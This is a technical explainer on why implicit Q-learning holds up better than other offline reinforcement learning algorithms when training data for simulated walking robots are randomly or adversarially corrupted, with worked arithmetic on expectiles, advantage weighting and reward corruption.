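# Why implicit Q-learning tolerates corrupted offline reinforcement learning data

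## Learning from a fixed dataset, and how the dataset is corrupted in experiments

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed dataset, without trials of its own. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) sought to improve on the behaviour in the dataset without estimating the value of actions that do not appear there. They assumed the data were correct. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) deliberately altered part of the data and trained IQL and several other algorithms on the result. IQL's performance fell less than that of most of the others, but it broke down in some tasks when the alterations affected the record of what happened after an action.

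### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, a program that chooses actions. At each step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and reaches a next state s'. The record (s, a, r, s') is called a transition, and the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. For a simulated walking robot, the state contains joint angles and velocities, the action is a set of joint torques, and most of the reward comes from moving forward.

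In the usual online setting, the agent alternates between gathering its own transitions and learning from them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe cases where this is too dangerous or too expensive. A hospital cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients, but it has records of the treatments its physicians gave. Offline reinforcement learning starts from such a dataset and has to find the best policy it can without collecting more data.

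"Best" means the largest sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one (own arithmetic). The learned functions V(s) and Q(s, a) estimate this discounted sum, V(s) from state s onwards and Q(s, a) after taking action a in state s.

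Q-learning, the classic way of finding a good Q, rests on a consistency condition. The worth of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. Training therefore moves Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target

r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum runs over every action a' possible in s'. An agent with an accurate Q needs nothing more, since it can pick the highest-valued action in each state.

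### Why unseen actions look too good

A neural network returns a value for any action, even one the dataset does not contain for that state. Its value for such an action is a guess based on whatever similar data exist. Some guesses are too low and some too high, and the maximum in the target selects the high ones.

Suppose that five actions are available in s' and each is truly worth 50. The network estimates the three recorded actions at 49, 50 and 51 and the two unseen ones at 42 and 60. The five estimates average 50.4, close to the true value, but the target uses the highest, 60, and so is 9.9 too high at γ = 0.99. Later updates carry the error back to the states that lead to s. If every state had one action overestimated by 10 in this way, the overestimate would settle at 0.99 × 10 / 0.01 = 990, compared with a true value of 50 (own arithmetic).

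An online agent that overrates an action will try it, get a lower reward than expected and reduce its estimate. An offline agent never receives that correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the underlying problem extrapolation error and measured its effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained one agent online for a million steps with DDPG, a standard algorithm that pairs a policy with a Q-network. A second agent used the same algorithm and learned from the same stored transitions as they came in, but never acted itself, and it did far worse in every trial. When they gave an offline agent a million transitions from an expert, it soon preferred actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

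### Imitation, pessimism, and learning only from recorded actions

One answer is to avoid estimating values. Behaviour cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions and ignores rewards and next states. It therefore cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones, so a dataset of mediocre behaviour yields a mediocre policy. Copying errors also compound, because one mistake can take the agent into states that the data never covered. According to Levine and colleagues, if the copy errs at a rate e on states like those in the data, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes in a run of H steps grows as H²e, even when every recorded action was optimal. The guarantee grows as He for a learner that can visit new states and obtain the right action there. With H = 1,000 and e = 0.001, H²e is 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, while He is 1 mistake (own arithmetic,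 leaving out a constant).

Pessimistic methods keep the Q-function and lower its values for unseen actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a term to the usual squared error that pushes Q down on the actions the current policy favours and up on the actions in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough weight on this term, CQL's estimate of its policy's value is no higher than the true value. The proof allows for having few records of an action, but it assumes that the records come from the real environment.

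EDAC and MSG make their value estimates pessimistic by using an ensemble, a set of Q-functions trained side by side. The functions' estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ for unseen actions, and the algorithms use a low estimate where the estimates differ widely. Such ensembles were among the strongest methods on clean benchmarks when Yang and colleagues ran their tests.

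IQL and a related method, Sparse Q-learning (SQL), compute their targets from recorded actions only, so they don't use estimated values of unseen actions to train the Q-function. They then obtain a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Kostrikov and colleagues presented this as a way to avoid a trade-off in earlier methods, where a looser constraint allows more improvement over the data but also more misestimation.

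All of these algorithms treat the dataset as reliable and unseen actions as risky, but corruption makes the dataset itself unreliable. As Yang and colleagues point out, a rule that holds a policy close to the data will also hold it close to corrupted data. So it is not obvious in advance which algorithm corruption should harm most.

### The corruption protocol

Sensors add noise, people enter wrong values, and storage or transmission can garble a record. Yang and colleagues also mention deliberate tampering and annotators who sometimes reward the wrong answer when rating language models. To imitate such faults in a controlled way, they started with datasets from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning, for three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Their main results use the "medium-replay" version, which consists of the experience an online agent gathered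 during training. This version therefore mixes poor and fairly good behaviour, which gives a learning algorithm something to improve on.

The corruption rate c is the share of transitions altered, and the scale ε is the size of each alteration. The main experiments set c = 0.3 and ε = 1, and each experiment alters only one of the four elements in 30% of the transitions.

| Altered element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
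|---|---|---|
| State s | s + λ·std(s), with λ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] for each dimension | The state within ε·std(s) of s that minimises Q_p(s, a) |
| Action a | a + λ·std(a), with λ drawn in the same way | The action within ε·std(a) of a that minimises Q_p(s, a) |
| Reward r | A new value drawn uniformly from [−30ε, 30ε] | −ε·r |
| Next state s' | s' + λ·std(s'), with λ drawn in the same way | The next state within ε·std(s') of s' that minimises Q_p(s', π_p(s')) |

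Here std is the standard deviation of each dimension over the whole dataset. At ε = 1, the random rule moves each number in a state or action by at most one standard deviation, and typically by much less, since the noise has a standard deviation 0.58 times that of the data (own arithmetic). The rule corrupts rewards more severely, discarding the old value and drawing a new one. Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because small random errors in reward tend to have little effect on offline algorithms.

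To corrupt the data adversarially, Yang and colleagues first trained an EDAC agent on the clean data, which gave them a Q-function Q_p and a policy π_p. They then picked 30% of the transitions at random and ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the chosen element to find the change within the permitted range that lowers Q_p the most. The result pairs a recorded action with a state in which it has a low value under Q_p, or a recorded state with a lower-valued action. Corrupting rewards requires no search, because at ε = 1 the rule simply flips the sign. A reward of 3 becomes −3, whereas the random rule could turn it into anything between −30 and 30, so for rewards the adversarial version is in one sense milder.

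In a real recording, the next state s' of one transition is also the state of the following one, so a faulty sensor reading would corrupt both. Yang and colleagues alter only one copy, which matters for everything that depends on s'. They argue that this isolates the vulnerability of each element, and that algorithms of this family commonly load separate (s, a, r, s') records into memory, where any entry can be corrupted independently. They leave corrupting both copies together to later work.

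Only the training data suffer. After three million training steps each agent acts in the clean simulator for ten runs of up to 1,000 steps, and the published figures average four random seeds, that is, four repetitions from different random starting points. The score is normalised:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score),

so 0 matches a policy that acts at random, 100 matches an expert, and a negative number is worse than random. IQL ran in a slightly altered form. The original draws its action from a Gaussian distribution, while Yang and colleagues gave it a policy that returns a single action for each state, because this did better on corrupted data.

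*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) still uses the protocol's rate of 0.3 and scale of 1 in its offline phase. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) instead replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of actions with uniformly random ones during data collection, on two tasks from a different benchmark, OGBench. If the simulator carries out the random actions, each transition is still a true record and only the behaviour gets worse, which would be an easier problem than false entries. Scores from the two tests are not comparable.

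### The average scores

Three robots and four elements make twelve settings for each kind of corruption. The table gives each method's average score over the twelve settings, as reported by Yang and colleagues, and the average percentage drop from that method's score on clean data.

| Method | Random: score | Random: loss | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
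| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |

BC loses little under corruption in large part because it never uses rewards or next states. In six of the twelve settings its training data are therefore in effect clean, and its scores there are identical under random and adversarial corruption. Its score is low even on clean data, and it stays low. The ensemble methods start high and fall much further. EDAC loses more than two thirds of its clean score and finishes level with BC. Random noise causes nearly all of that loss. The adversarial attack uses an EDAC critic, which might bias the test against EDAC, but it lowers the score by only another 1.8 points.

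On average, IQL scores 8.1 points higher than CQL under random corruption and 6.5 points higher under adversarial corruption. These averages are more reliable than the scores for individual settings, which are noisy with four seeds (IQL scores 69.7 ± 18.8 on Hopper with random rewards). Yang and colleagues also tried UWMSG, a version of MSG designed to resist corruption by giving less weight to uncertain data. It scored 34.0 under random corruption and 20.0 under adversarial corruption, both below unmodified IQL. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, still describe IQL as a top performer in this setting, but note that even robust algorithms fail under observation corruption and mixtures of corruption.

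In an appendix, Yang and colleagues report that Decision Transformer, which treats a whole run as a sequence and predicts the next action from the history, scores higher than IQL on average, with 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption. Its advantage comes from the settings where next states are corrupted. Decision Transformer stores no separate next state, so for this method next-state corruption is the same as observation corruption. Over the nine settings that leave next states alone, IQL averages 52.0 under random corruption against 44.2 for Decision Transformer, and 41.0 against 40.1 under adversarial corruption (own arithmetic from the published scores).

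IQL's own results split the same way. Its average is 18.6 in the three settings with randomly altered next states and 9.3 with adversarially altered ones. BC, which does not use next states, scores 23.8 in both (own arithmetic).

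## How IQL learns without asking about unseen actions

The simplest way to keep unseen actions out of the Bellman target is to drop the maximum and use the action that the dataset records next. The target becomes

r + γQ(s', a'),

where a' is the action that the data-collecting agent actually took in s'. This rule, known as SARSA, needs Q only at pairs of state and action that occur in the data. Its drawback is that a squared loss makes Q settle on the average of its targets. Q then measures how good it is to take action a and afterwards carry on as the dataset does, mistakes included.

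An algorithm can still improve on that behaviour once, by favouring the recorded actions with the highest Q. For walking robots, this works nearly as well as IQL. Kostrikov and colleagues report that Onestep RL, a method of this kind, scores a total of 684.6 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for IQL. On six Ant Maze datasets, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, Onestep RL scores 125.3 and IQL scores 378.0. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few good runs or none, so a policy has to join useful parts of different runs. That requires a Q that assumes sensible choices at every later step.

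Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small U-shaped maze. Their dataset contained one optimal run and 99 runs of random actions, and the only reward came from reaching the goal. Under the SARSA rule, the values faded to almost nothing a short way from the goal, because random behaviour rarely gets there, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL's values stayed close to the optimal ones. Like SARSA, IQL trains only on recorded actions, but it replaces the average over those actions with a statistic weighted towards the best of them.

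### An expectile in place of the maximum

The statistic is the expectile. For a set of numbers x and a setting τ between 0 and 1, the expectile is the number m that minimises the average of

|τ − 1(x < m)| · (x − m)²,

where 1(x < m) equals 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. A number above m therefore contributes τ times its squared distance, and a number below m contributes 1 − τ times its squared distance. At τ = 0.5 both sides count equally and m is the ordinary mean. At τ = 0.7 each number above m pulls 7/3 times as hard as a number equally far below it, so m settles above the mean.

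IQL trains a separate network V(s) to output this expectile of the Q-values of the actions recorded in s. Its first loss, averaged over the dataset, is

L_V = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, −1 and +1, with Q-values of 0 and 1. The mean would give V = 0.5. With τ = 0.7, IQL weights the better action's error by 0.7 and the other's by 0.3, so V rises above the mean until 0.7 × (1 − V) = 0.3 × V, which gives V = 0.7. In this example V always equals τ, so τ = 0.9 would give V = 0.9 (own arithmetic).

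Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues proved in *IDQL* (2023) that such a V is the ordinary average of Q under a policy that reweights the dataset's actions. This implicit policy multiplies the probability of each action by τ if its Q lies above V and by 1 − τ if it lies below. In the example, it takes +1 seven times in ten. A higher τ moves it further from the data.

Kostrikov and colleagues also prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest value, under the best policy that the data support, of any action that the data-collecting policy had a nonzero probability of taking in s. The proof first shows that the expectile of any random quantity with an upper bound never exceeds the quantity's highest possible value and never falls as τ rises, so it converges to that value. The same reasoning then applies to all later states at once, because the target for Q contains V of the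 next state. Raising τ from 0.5 toward 1 therefore moves IQL from SARSA toward Q-learning restricted to the dataset's actions.

The proof assumes that Q and V solve their training problems exactly and that rewards and next states come from the real environment. Its result also holds only in the limit as τ approaches 1, and the values used in practice are far from that limit. If the better of the two actions makes up only 1% of the records, V is 0.02 at τ = 0.7, 0.08 at τ = 0.9, and 0.5 only at τ = 0.99 (own arithmetic). Kostrikov and colleagues note that a larger τ approximates the maximum better but makes the training problem harder. They tune τ, using 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for Ant Maze.

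When states are continuous, the dataset rarely contains the same state twice, so most states have only one recorded action. If V could fit every record separately, V(s) would equal Q(s, a) at those states, whatever the value of τ. The expectile does something useful only because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar states, so the actions recorded in neighbouring states act as alternatives to one another. Kostrikov and colleagues explicitly rely on this. V's accuracy therefore depends on a state having neighbours, which becomes important once corruption moves a state away from the rest.

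### Why V and Q are separate networks

IQL could do without V by applying the expectile loss directly to the targets r + γQ(s', a'). Kostrikov and colleagues derive this version first but reject it because the targets vary with both the choice of action, which the agent controls, and chance in the environment's transitions, which it doesn't. An expectile over raw targets gives more weight to the high ones in both cases, so a lucky transition can raise the estimated value.

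Suppose a state has one recorded action, which leads with equal probability to a next state worth 100 or one worth 0. Ignoring the discount, the action is worth 50. But the expectile of the raw targets is 70 at τ = 0.7 and 90 at τ = 0.9 (my arithmetic), so an agent trained this way would favor risky actions.

IQL therefore splits the work. The second loss trains Q with an ordinary squared error,

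L_Q = (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²,

which averages over whatever followed the action. Only then does the expectile in L_V compare actions. In the example Q is 50, and V, with one action to choose from, is also 50.

*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) points out that a separate V is unnecessary when the environment is deterministic, and applies the expectile loss directly to Q in its experiments. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) likewise treats the version without V as the basic one and adds V for stochastic environments. Corrupted data weaken the case for this shortcut even in a deterministic simulator, because two records with nearly the same state and action can carry very different rewards or next states. A reward raised by corruption looks just like a lucky outcome, and applying the expectile loss directly to Q would favour it, while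 the squared loss averages it with the others.

If a transition with reward 1 leads into the two-action state above, its target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 1.693. SARSA targets would average 1.495, and a maximum over the recorded actions would give 1.99 (own arithmetic). Repeating these updates carries the value of good recorded actions back through the states that lead to them.

### Target networks and clipped double Q-learning

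IQL trains V on estimates from Q and Q on estimates from V, so each network's updates shift its own later targets. To slow this feedback, IQL keeps a target network, a second copy of Q that changes more gradually. After every step the copy keeps 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the trained network, so it needs about 138 steps to close half of any gap between them (own arithmetic). Many algorithms use such a copy to compute the target for Q. IQL uses V in that target instead, and uses the slow copy of Q to compute the loss for V and the weights on the policy's training examples.

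The second safeguard is clipped double Q-learning. IQL trains two Q-functions, which start from different random weights and learn from the same targets, and uses the smaller value when training V and the policy. If both estimates were right on average and had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller would be 0.56 below the truth on average (own arithmetic). Networks trained on the same data make similar errors, so the real difference is probably smaller. Taking the smaller value still lowers the estimate most where the two functions disagree most. Yang and colleagues found that this helps against most kinds of corruption but harms IQL when the recorded next states are false.

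Recent work still uses IQL in this form. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) takes the minimum of two target Q-functions for both V and the advantage, typically with τ = 0.7. It calls the resulting value estimates conservative, which is fair compared with a maximum, but they are optimistic compared with an average. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains robot policies across a fleet, keeps the asymmetric target but learns a distribution of values and takes a quantile from it instead of using a single expectile.

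### Advantage-weighted regression

Q and V do not yet say how to act. Choosing the action with the highest Q would bring unseen actions back in, so IQL obtains its policy by weighted imitation. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of a recorded action, meaning how much better it is than the state's reference value. The third loss trains the policy π to maximise, on average over the dataset,

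exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s).

Training on the logarithm alone would be behaviour cloning. The exponential factor sets how much each record counts. At β = 0 every record counts the same, and as β grows, the policy concentrates on the recorded actions with the highest Q.

With a deterministic policy, which Yang and colleagues use, the loss becomes a weighted squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action. The best output for a state is then the weighted average of its recorded actions. In the two-action state with β = 3, the action −1 has an advantage of −0.7 and a weight of exp(−2.1) = 0.122. The action +1 has an advantage of 0.3 and a weight of exp(0.9) = 2.460. The policy outputs

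(2.460 × 1 + 0.122 × (−1)) / (2.460 + 0.122) ≈ 0.905,

whereas behaviour cloning would output 0. With β = 0.5, which Kostrikov and colleagues use for some manipulation tasks, the answer would be only 0.245 (own arithmetic).

V cancels out of this average because changing V(s) multiplies both weights by the same factor. The balance between the two actions therefore depends only on β and the gap between their Q-values. V determines how much weight the state gets relative to other states when one network is trained on all of them. An error in Q for one action therefore distorts the balance between actions within a state, while an error in V(s) mostly gives that state too much or too little weight in the policy network's training.

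IQL also caps the weight at 100. With β = 3, the cap applies once the advantage exceeds 1.54 (own arithmetic), so overrating an action beyond that point doesn't increase its record's weight. There is no corresponding floor, so a record with a sufficiently poor advantage gets a weight close to zero and has almost no effect on the policy's training.

The output of 0.905 is itself an unseen action. IQL never evaluates it, and relies on the assumption that a blend of recorded actions, weighted towards the good ones, will be good. This fails if the good actions form separate groups and the middle is bad, as when an obstacle can be passed on the left or on the right. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues raise the same objection to the original IQL's single-peaked Gaussian policy. In a small test with three separate actions, the Gaussian misrepresented the implicit policy, the one V describes, at every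 value of β they tried. They also point out that the exponential weights do not match the implicit policy. In the two-action state, the implicit policy takes +1 in 70% of cases, but the exponential weights put 95% of the total on it (own arithmetic).

Their replacement, IDQL, trains a more flexible model to imitate the dataset, draws several candidate actions from it, and uses Q to choose among them. The model can represent several peaks, but IDQL has to evaluate candidates that the dataset may not contain. Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised an earlier method, BCQ, for doing this. Another alternative moves the policy's own action in the direction that raises Q, with a term that keeps it near the data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found this at least as good as advantage weighting in 15 of 16 settings, after tuning each separately. That approach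 also relies on Q being accurate away from the recorded actions. IQL's policy step is thus more cautious, but it is known to sacrifice some performance.

### The usual settings and how much they matter

For locomotion tasks, the usual settings are τ = 0.7, β = 3 and γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues keep them fixed in all their experiments. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Each training step uses 256 records and updates V, then Q, then the slow copy of Q.

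The policy does not appear in L_V or L_Q, so in principle it can be trained alongside the value functions or after them. Kostrikov and colleagues describe two stages and say that either schedule is possible. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested variations of the official code, which trains everything together, on the D4RL locomotion tasks. Training the policy afterwards lowered the total score by 16.3%, a larger drop than one would expect from the three losses.

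Kang and colleagues found that several other changes lowered performance by about as much. The drop was 16.2% when τ was too high, 14.4% with a lower learning rate for the policy, and 17.2% without reward normalisation. The last result follows from the exponential weights. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every advantage by ten, which has the same effect on the weights as raising β from 3 to 30. To prevent this, the official code rescales rewards by the difference between the best and worst total reward of any run in the dataset. These tests all used clean data, but they suggest that IQL's scores reflect a particular, well-tuned implementation. That is a reason for caution when a corruption experiment changes one part of the implementation and attributes the whole difference to the idea behind that part.

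### Where a corrupted record enters

The three losses use the four elements of a record in different places. In the table, "indirect" means the element does not appear in the loss but affects it through values that other losses have trained.

| Altered element | Loss for V | Loss for Q | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | Input to Q and to V | Input to Q | Input to Q and V in the weight, and to the policy |
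| Action a | Input to Q | Input to Q | Input to Q in the weight, and the action to imitate |
| Reward r | Indirect, through Q | Part of the target | Indirect, through Q and V |
| Next state s' | Indirect, through Q | Input to V in the target | Indirect, through Q and V |

A false state or action enters all three losses directly. A false reward or next state enters only the loss for Q, so the policy is never trained to copy it. It affects the policy only through Q and V, after passing through the squared loss, the minimum of two Q-functions and the cap on the weights.

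Rewards and next states both enter training only through this target, but they affect it differently. An error in the reward shifts the target by exactly the same amount, while the error from a false next state depends on the value that the neural network V outputs for that state.

In an intact dataset, s' normally reappears as the s of the next record, so the V-loss has trained V at the states where the Q-loss uses it. Altering s' alone breaks this link and can produce a combination of joint angles and velocities that no recorded robot ever had. Altering s alone also breaks the link, because the true state then survives only as the previous record's s', but that state is still real and usually has real neighbours in the data.

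*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) states that the expectile of any bounded quantity stays within that quantity's range. If the fit is exact, V at a recorded state therefore cannot exceed the highest Q among the actions recorded there. This guarantee does not cover an altered s', which has no recorded actions. No loss has trained V there, so the network can return a value far outside the range of the data.

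A method that evaluates its own policy in the target computes Q(s', π(s')), so a corrupted s' gives it both an unfamiliar state and whatever action the policy proposes there. IQL computes V(s'), which removes the action from the calculation, but it still treats every recorded s' as a real state. None of the three losses corrects V at a false s', and any error there enters Q(s, a), then V(s), and then the targets of the records that lead to s.

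## Corrupted rewards

Corrupted rewards affect IQL's training only through the targets for Q. Minimizing the squared loss fits Q to the mean of those targets, so reward errors that average to zero cancel out if the network gives nearly the same value to many similar records.

### Random noise

The random corruption that Yang and colleagues apply comes close to this case, because the replacement rewards, drawn between −30ε and 30ε, average zero. At a corruption rate of 30%, similar transitions with true reward r have an average recorded reward of 0.7r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r. These averages all shrink by the same factor, so the best policy for r is also best for 0.7r.

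With r = 3 and ε = 1, the recorded rewards average 2.1 with a standard deviation of 9.6, so a single record carries almost no information about the true reward. Averaging 100 similar records reduces the standard error to about 1, and 1,000 records reduce it to about 0.3 (own arithmetic). IQL never computes such averages explicitly. Its Q-network averages records only to the extent that it gives similar outputs for similar states and actions.

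A network with enough capacity could instead memorise the noise. If one record had a false reward of 25 in place of 3, its Q-value would rise by 22 and its weight in the policy loss would reach the cap of 100. A false reward of −25 would push the weight almost to zero. The policy would mostly imitate the records that happened to draw high rewards. Because the draw has nothing to do with how good the action was, these records are a random sample of the dataset, and imitating them amounts to behaviour cloning on less data.

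With random rewards at ε = 1, IQL scores 65.3 on Walker2d and 69.7 on Hopper, far above BC's 16.0 and 19.5. The network must therefore average out most of the noise on these two robots. HalfCheetah provides weaker evidence of this, because IQL's 42.3 is not far above BC's 35.8.

Clipped double Q-learning probably helps too, because it lowers the estimate wherever the two Q-functions have fitted the noise differently. It can't remove noise that both have memorised in the same way, which can happen because they learn from the same targets.

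The range of the noise also matters. A reward of 3 at every step gives a discounted value of 300, so a false reward of at most 30 changes a target of that size by at most about a tenth (own arithmetic). Yang and colleagues collected 2,048 targets from trained agents and found that corrupted rewards hardly changed their distribution, whereas corrupted next states made it heavy-tailed.

### The sign flip

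The adversarial rule replaces r with −εr in 30% of the records. The average reward becomes 0.7r − 0.3εr, which is 0.4r at ε = 1 and 0.1r at ε = 2. The ranking of actions stays the same until ε reaches 7/3, where the average reward is zero, and reverses beyond that point (own arithmetic).

Shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the policy that IQL learns, because it affects the policy weights in the same way as lowering β. The flip has the same effect as lowering β from 3 to 1.2 at ε = 1, and to 0.3 at ε = 2. In the two-action state used earlier, where the better action is +1 and the worse one −1, the policy's output falls from 0.905 to 0.54 and then to 0.15, close to the 0 that behaviour cloning gives (own arithmetic).

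The table shows this arithmetic beside IQL's scores on the two robots that Yang and colleagues tested at both scales. The first three columns of figures are this report's arithmetic.

| Corruption of 30% of rewards | Average reward | Standard deviation if r = 3 | Equivalent β | IQL, Walker2d | IQL, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 1 | 0.7r | 9.6 | 2.1 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 0.7r | 19.0 | 2.1 | 56.0 | 62.1 |
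| Sign flip, ε = 1 | 0.4r | 2.7 | 1.2 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Sign flip, ε = 2 | 0.1r | 4.1 | 0.3 | 22.9 | 24.7 |

Doubling the scale of the random noise does not change the average reward and lowers IQL's score by 8 or 9 points. Doubling the scale of the flip cuts the average reward to a quarter and lowers the score by 51 points on Walker2d and 33 on Hopper, leaving IQL only 5 to 7 points above BC. One would expect these results if the squared loss recovers the average reward and the size of that average determines how far the policy departs from imitation.

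The example fits the results less well at ε = 1. The drop in output from 0.905 to 0.54 suggests a considerable loss, yet on Walker2d the flip at ε = 1 gives the best score in the table. One possible reason is that real advantages are larger than in the example. If the two actions differed in value by 3 instead of 1, the output would be 1.00 on clean data, 0.95 under the flip at ε = 1, and 0.42 at ε = 2 (own arithmetic). The first flip would barely change the policy, and the second would remove most of its preference.

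The effect also depends on whether the program rescales rewards before or after corrupting them. The official code's rescaling divides rewards by the gap between the best and worst returns. Applying it after the flip would undo much of the shrinkage. At ε = 1, the gap between good and bad long runs would fall to roughly 0.4 of its old size, and dividing by it would bring the equivalent β back to about 3 (own arithmetic). If the program rescaled first, the shrinkage would remain.

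Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built their released code on CORL, an open-source library of offline reinforcement learning algorithms, and their paper's list of training settings does not mention reward rescaling. Implementations of IQL differ in whether they include this step. A PyTorch version indexed by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, omits it, and users are advised to add it themselves.

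Even with rescaling, the flip at ε = 2 would be hard to learn from, because dividing by a smaller gap enlarges the noise along with the signal. The standard deviation is 2.3 times the average reward at ε = 1 and 13.7 times at ε = 2 (own arithmetic). The collapse could therefore come from weak advantages, noise that the network fails to average out, or both. Raising β to 30 at ε = 2 would help separate the two causes, but Yang and colleagues kept β at 3 throughout.

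At ε = 2, 70% of the rewards are untouched, so the data still contain enough correct information to learn from. RIQL uses a Huber loss, which is less sensitive to outlying targets than a squared loss. With the same β, it scores 81.1 on Walker2d and 35.5 on Hopper in this setting.

### IQL against other algorithms

IQL is not the best algorithm under every kind of reward corruption. The table gives averages over the three robots at ε = 1, calculated for this report from the published scores.

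| Method | Random rewards | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| CQL | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| SQL | 42.6 | 59.6 |
| BC | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| MSG | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 39.6 |

CQL nearly matches IQL under random noise, and SQL scores slightly higher than IQL under the flip, but neither does well under both. CQL's average under the flip is low mostly because it scores −1.7 on HalfCheetah.

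EDAC suffers more from random noise than from the flip, plausibly because its policy moves towards the action with the highest estimated value. It can therefore favour actions whose estimates the noise has inflated, including unseen actions. Yang and colleagues report that EDAC and MSG are already highly sensitive to random rewards at a corruption rate of 0.1.

At ε = 2, weighted imitation alone did not keep an algorithm from falling below BC. SQL uses it, as IQL does, but under the flip SQL drops to −0.3 on Walker2d and 0.6 on Hopper, about the same level as EDAC. CQL scores 28.4 and 22.9, close to IQL. I know of no test that explains why IQL falls to roughly the level of BC while SQL falls below it.

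### Sparse rewards

Averaging works in locomotion because almost every record contains some reward, but in Ant Maze the robot earns a reward only at the goal. Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the rewards in four Ant Maze datasets, drawing the false values on a scale of 30, and IQL scored between 0.6 and 12.4. When they corrupted actions in the same datasets instead, IQL scored between 33.1 and 65.6, so it was able to learn these tasks.

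If the goal is worth 1, the false rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 7.7 to every record's target. Fifty steps from the goal, moving one step closer raises the value by only about 0.006, because the discount removes 1% of the value per step. Reducing the noise to that size by averaging alone would take about 1.6 million similar records (own arithmetic). This exaggerates the difficulty, since a network also smooths its values across neighbouring states instead of estimating each one separately. But it shows why a level of noise that lowers performance only slightly in Walker2d can hide the reward in a maze.

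The settings may have worsened the results, since Yang and colleagues kept τ at 0.7 here instead of the usual 0.9 for Ant Maze. RIQL, with parameters tuned for each dataset, scored between 20.2 and 61.0 under the same reward corruption.

### Whether the rewards were needed at all

The tolerance may instead come mostly from the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline algorithms on datasets after replacing every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The agents still performed well on many datasets, and some outperformed agents trained on the true reward. On Hopper, the agents trained on wrong rewards kept the robot upright for longer than the policies that had collected the data.

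Li and colleagues attribute this to properties of both the algorithms and the data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids actions whose consequences the data don't show. Over a long horizon, this becomes a preference for staying in states that the data cover, which they call a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward, whether or not it is correct, among policies that stay within the data.

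Staying within the data must then be a good strategy. In Hopper and Walker2d, a run ends when the robot falls, so a policy can stay within the data for a long time only by keeping the robot upright. In most of these datasets, longer runs also have higher returns. Staying within expert data is also a good strategy because it requires following the expert.

The two parts work together in a small grid world. The true reward was +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava, and recording stopped when a run touched the lava. A pessimistic learner assigned the lowest possible return to runs cut short. It reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning on the same data failed. Cloning chooses a recorded action at each step without checking whether it leads to a place where the recordings stop.

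IQL was one of five algorithms in the main experiments, which covered 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with ten seeds each. IQL has no explicit pessimism, and Li and colleagues do not prove their result for it. It still did well with wrong rewards on some datasets where run length was strongly linked to return. It was more robust than CQL, which failed almost completely on the Walker2d datasets. On expert data, IQL reached expert level for Walker2d and HalfCheetah but scored lower for Hopper. On the robot-arm tasks, its success rate declined gradually as the rewards moved further from the truth, and in many cases was only slightly below BC's.

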